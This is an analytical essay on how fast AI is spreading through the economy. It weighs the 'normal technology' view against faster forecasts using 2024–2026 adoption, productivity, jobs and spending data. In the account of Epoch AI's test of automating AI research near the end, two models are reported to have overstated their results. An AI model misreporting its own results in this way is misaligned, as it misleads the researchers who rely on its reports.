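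An AI worker should be even easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. An employer cannot be sure how good a job applicant is, but could order another copy of a model it has already tested. Patel therefore treated AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models could not yet do the work of knowledge workers. By his estimate, that revenue was about 10,000 times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year.

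Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job involves many such small judgements, so nobody can build a training programme for all of them. Employers value people because they can pick these things up by themselves. Patel expected it to take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as a person does.

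This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unwritten knowledge, except that Patel saw a defect in the models that research could remove. If Patel was right, the slow uptake of 2025 is weak evidence of what will happen once the defect is gone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a middle position in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that diffusion lags are real and do not come only from the limits of the models. He expected AI's spread to be "extremely fast, but not instant". A developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but a large food company adopts it many months later than a start-up does because its legal and security staff have to approve the tool, its leaders have to justify the cost, and its managers have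 to plan the rollout to thousands of developers.

Amodei had a hunch that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away. Revenues in the trillions might follow a year or two later, or at most five. Amodei has an interest in predicting fast sales, but Anthropic's spending gives some idea of how confident he was. The company has to reserve computing power a year or two in advance. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but Amodei would not buy enough computing power for that growth to continue through 2027, because the company could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late.

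Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better systems cannot remove them. Regulators still have to approve medical devices, somebody has to accept liability for mistakes, and some changes require many organisations to act together. The comparison with immigrants has the same problem, since a competent surgeon who moves abroad may have to requalify before operating. The comparison works better for the many office jobs that need no licence.

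In his keynote, Narayanan also objected to the idea of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers, because that approach had failed with electric power in factories. The parallel is imperfect, because power was a small part of a factory's costs and a cheaper source saved little by itself. In most office work, wages are the largest cost, so AI that did whole jobs more cheaply could save a firm a lot of money even if nothing else changed. But if it did only nine tenths of a job, the firm would have to reorganise so that people could do the rest, which is the slow process Narayanan describes.

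*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a broader objection to the example of electricity. Earlier technologies complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it, so AI may not belong in the same reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. But the essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The objection is a good reason to be less confident that AI will take decades to spread, but it does not supply a faster forecast, because a technology with no precedent has no base rate.

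### A few powerful adopters

National output rises only when many firms change how they work, but some of AI's effects may not depend on that. The AI Futures Project expects AI to matter mainly through its use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

The laboratories face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use their newest models immediately. In the group's scenario, AI speeds up AI research there until that research produces superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. Such systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the wider outlook behind this scenario. People who hold it accept that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but expect superintelligence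 to transform the world "very shortly after arriving".

The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd formula matched what four popular AI models suggested when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denies using AI for this. If it did, one short chatbot session affected world trade, and hours of use would be a poor measure of AI's importance. The American Defense Department also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The contracts are evidence that the armed forces have access to the technology, but outsiders can learn little from them about how the armed forces use it.

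Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would leave the external bottlenecks in place. Narayanan adds that "self-improvement" could mean very different things. A model might suggest many small changes to its own design and automatically keep those that worked, which he regards as an extension of existing methods. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas contribute to AI. Only the second would come close to what the AI Futures Project has in mind.

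In February 2026 Amodei estimated that AI coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier. Anthropic's staff had the latest tools and strong reasons to use them, so slow adoption is an unlikely explanation for why the gain was not larger. The models' remaining weaknesses and the parts of research that they did not speed up are more plausible explanations. The estimate had also at least tripled in six months, so it is a poor guide to the gain a year later.

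External bottlenecks can also shrink. Clinical trials often take a decade or more, but Amodei pointed out that covid vaccines reached the public in about a year and a half. Governments and companies can move much faster when they think the stakes are high enough, and very capable AI might give them a reason to. He also gave a slower example, polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate in the remotest places decades after a vaccine became available.

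Another objection to the idea that a few adopters are enough is historical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites Jeffrey Ding's work on past technological revolutions. Ding argues that the balance of power between countries depended on which could spread a technology through its economy, not on which pioneered it. On that view, a government with the best AI would gain less if most of its country's firms hardly used it.

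Sarma and colleagues also describe a future in which AI advances quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. People outside would have little idea of what the systems could do until AI companies deployed them. Neither adoption surveys nor productivity statistics would show any of the change. Economic output would also grow quickly only if other industries used the results, and the AI Futures Project itself expects greater barriers in those industries, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

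## What the adoption and productivity data of 2025 and 2026 show

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming to show how lightly people use AI at work. The survey estimated that AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The three economists now repeat it every quarter, and the US Census Bureau, the pollster Gallup and the payments company Ramp publish their own series. Their estimates of how common AI use is vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

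### Users, hours and spending

Bick and colleagues survey a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", as well as how heavily they use it and how much time it saves. The first row of the table comes from their published series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The other rows come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The 2024 figures are for the third quarter or close to it.

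| Measure | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The hours series starts above the highest estimate from August 2024, probably because the method changed, so reporting a rise "from 3.5 to 6.3 percent" would overstate the growth.

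Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. Assuming that the people who used AI in a given week account for all the assisted hours and work as long as everyone else, AI helped with about 15 percent of their working hours in 2024 and 16 percent in 2026. By that estimate, heavier use per person explains only about a quarter of the increase.

A logistic curve through the two figures for hours, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a slope of about 0.26, half the slope Griliches found for hybrid corn in Alabama. On this curve, AI would be used in half of all work hours in about 2036, compared with about 2061 on a straight line through the same figures. Two rounded figures are not enough to determine which path adoption is following, and the true ceiling could be well below 100 percent.

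Gallup's data suggest that regular use is accelerating. Its February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees found that half used AI at work, 28 percent used it at least a few times a week and 13 percent used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The share using it at least a few times a week had risen from 11 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in June 2025, as Epoch AI noted, so it gained eight points in about two years and then nine in eight months. Gallup finds more users overall than Bick and colleagues do, but its figure for daily use is close to the 12 percent they found in November 2025. People probably agree more on what counts as daily use than on whether asking a chatbot an occasional question counts as using AI for their job.

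Every two weeks, the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses and asks whether each one used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, according to the table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the data kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. A year earlier the figure was 17.3 percent.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. A chart that joins the results from before and after that change would show AI use rising by more than two thirds within weeks. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used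 to be called AI. The share slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and recovered two weeks later, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Between the two changes of wording, the share of firms using AI rose with a logistic slope of about 0.5, again assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. That is almost exactly the slope for hybrid corn in Alabama. At that rate, AI use would take about eight years to rise from 12 to 88 percent of firms.

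### Why firm surveys disagree

Surveys put AI adoption in America in late 2025 at 18, 41 or 78 percent, depending on what they measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares the three figures. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, while Bick and colleagues found that 41 percent of workers did. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, whether or not those workers used it themselves.

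The AI adoption rate depends on whether one counts firms that use AI, workers at those firms, or workers who use it themselves. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each do not use AI, and a tenth firm with 910 employees does. Only 10 percent of firms have adopted AI, but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that has. If 200 of the tenth firm's employees use it, 20 percent of all workers do. American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. About 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ 56 percent of workers.

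Allen thinks differences in samples and units explain most of the gap. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only from 18 to 32 percent. That leaves a 46-point gap between two surveys that are both supposed to describe where Americans work. Allen thinks it likely that firms answering the Census Bureau may assume it is asking about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. Only about one firm in ten answered the Census survey in the period Bonney and colleagues studied, which adds uncertainty.

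Executives may also report high adoption even when use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards, avoids some of these problems by observing payments. It counts a customer as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month, even a single employee's subscription. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure reached 56.8 percent in October 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) points out that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers are also probably earlier adopters than most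 firms.

In 2025, Epoch AI reweighted Ramp's data to match the national mix of industries, found that nearly 40 percent of businesses were paying for AI, and fitted an S-curve that forecast about 80 percent by 2028. If the ceiling is 100 percent, such a curve should be at roughly 57 to 63 percent in October 2026, depending on when in 2028 it passes 80. Ramp's headline rate of 56.8 percent is at the bottom of that range. The comparison probably makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because the headline rate gives more weight to technology and finance firms than Epoch AI's version did. Adoption rose by 0.7 points in September and one point in October. At about 0.9 points a month, it would reach 80 percent at the end of 2028, so the forecast is still plausible but leaves little room for a slowdown.

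Even if the forecast comes true, we will learn little from it about how much firms use AI. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, about the price of one cheap subscription, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200. Bick and colleagues describe the same unevenness among workers in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations, and fewer than 3 percent of job tasks have that level of use.

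The number of users clearly favours the people who expected AI to spread fast. But AI assists with only about a sixteenth of work hours three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that diffusion will take "decades". The current trend suggests that AI will reach half of work hours in a decade or so, at the short end of that prediction.

### Friction or missing ability

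Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that the most common reason firms gave for not adopting AI was that they had no use for it, and this still seems to be the case. In North Carolina, about 63 percent of firms with no plans to use AI say it is not applicable to their business, according to the Independent Tribune, a local newspaper. The next most common reasons are lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security.

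The answer "not applicable" could support either side, because the surveys do not distinguish missing abilities from friction. A roofing firm may give that answer because AI cannot lay tiles, which is a missing ability, or because its owner has not noticed that AI can write quotes and chase unpaid bills, which is friction.

The obstacles that workers mention look more like friction, since better models would not obviously remove them. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Others feel unprepared or fear that AI will replace them.

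The figures on tasks also suggest friction. For more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. If AI is good enough for one worker in five, its limited ability alone probably does not explain why most of the others do not use it, although some of them may do harder versions of the same task.

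Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but the share of a typical user's working time in which AI helped barely changed. That is hard to explain if weak models were the main obstacle. However, newer users are probably lighter users, which would hold the average down, and Dwarkesh Patel's argument is specifically about learning on the job, an ability models may still lack.

Software is the best evidence for Patel's side. Kharazian describes "hypergrowth" in spending by engineering teams in early 2026, and in October those teams still accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. When AI became good at a valuable kind of work, firms bought a lot of it within months. But programmers are used to new tools and can test the results quickly, so there were unusually few obstacles to adoption.

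Regulation has not kept AI out of health care. In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms. The survey question covers any business function, so the figure includes clinics that use AI only for billing and does not show that doctors are letting AI make decisions.

For most office work, then, the evidence favours friction, though only moderately. In software, adoption has followed ability closely.

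### Profits, productivity and jobs

Companies may exaggerate their use of AI in surveys. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) instead used annual reports to the US securities regulator, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements. They extracted every paragraph mentioning AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). The share scoring 4 or 5, which means at least production use with an expected financial return, rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. Technology companies made up two thirds of those scoring 5. Among banks, 85 percent scored 3, meaning they used AI in particular products or processes but did not yet stress its financial effect.

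Profit margins formed a J-curve across adoption scores. Technology companies that scored 1 had an average net margin of 14.4 percent, those that scored 3 had 12.4 percent, and those that scored 5 had 17.4 percent. However, the economic theory of the J-curve predicts that the same firms will lose ground and then gain it, and these figures mostly compare different companies. Yu and colleagues make no causal claim, and the highest scorers include companies such as Meta, which was very profitable long before generative AI. Revenue per employee, which Yu and colleagues used to measure productivity, had no significant link with adoption.

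In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Those surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a percent a year.

Official productivity statistics, which divide the economy's output by hours worked, cannot easily detect gains this small. The share of work hours that AI saves rose by 0.6 points between 2024 and the spring of 2026. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, annual productivity growth would have been about a third of a percentage point higher. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, and the rate often varies by more than that third of a point for reasons unrelated to AI. A single year's growth figure therefore cannot show whether AI had an effect. Data on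 separate industries could be more informative. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Fed found gains that varied by sector and projected that they would strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 about the previous six months, 2.3 percent said AI had raised employment, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

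Comparisons between firms give conflicting results. Kharazian (2026) uses data on more than 21,000 American firms in *Does AI eliminate jobs?* and finds that employment grew by 10 percent at firms that adopted AI. Bonney and colleagues find in the Census data that firms using AI in more of their functions were more likely to report job cuts because of it. The first result is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be quicker to buy new software. The second is also a correlation, but it fits the view that larger effects on jobs come only when firms build AI into how they operate.

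AI's effect on jobs should appear early in call centres, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment in the industry was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This timing suggests AI may have contributed, but weaker demand, ordinary automation or firms moving support to websites could also explain the decline. In the Philippines, by contrast, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

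In Ramp's data, customer service and support teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October. If American firms began buying AI for customer service on a large scale only that summer, it can hardly explain most of an employment decline that started in 2024. But they may have bought it earlier as part of other software, which Ramp would not count. Even if AI caused the whole decline, employment in one of the most exposed industries fell by only about 2 percent a year, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect than to a sudden collapse.

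### A few heavy users

Spending on AI is already highly concentrated. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Use also varies widely. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10 percent of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much text per user as typical ones.

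These firms do not seem to have handed their work over to AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when Ramp's customers use AI. Agents working around the clock without supervision would run as much on Sundays as on Tuesdays. But Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. This measure would not detect agents that employees start on a weekday and leave running overnight, but it is still good evidence that people direct most business use of AI, at least outside the AI laboratories.

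The AI Futures Project's argument depends on what happens inside those laboratories, and two tests from October 2026 support different conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

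Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

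The results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment well is a different skill from having a new idea. They fit Narayanan's expectation that self-improvement will help more with efficiency than with creativity, but the support is slight because Epoch AI tested only one invention and the two studies used different models. Efficient experiments are also valuable because computing power is scarce. A laboratory that needs less than half as much of it for each result can try more than twice as many ideas, including those of its human staff.

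So far the evidence moderately favours the view that narrow adoption has not had large economic effects, but we can infer much less from it about the next few years. If the trend in *TasteVal* continued for another year, AI's advantage over the best human attempts would grow from 2.3-fold to about 37-fold, and even a much smaller gain could speed up AI research considerably.
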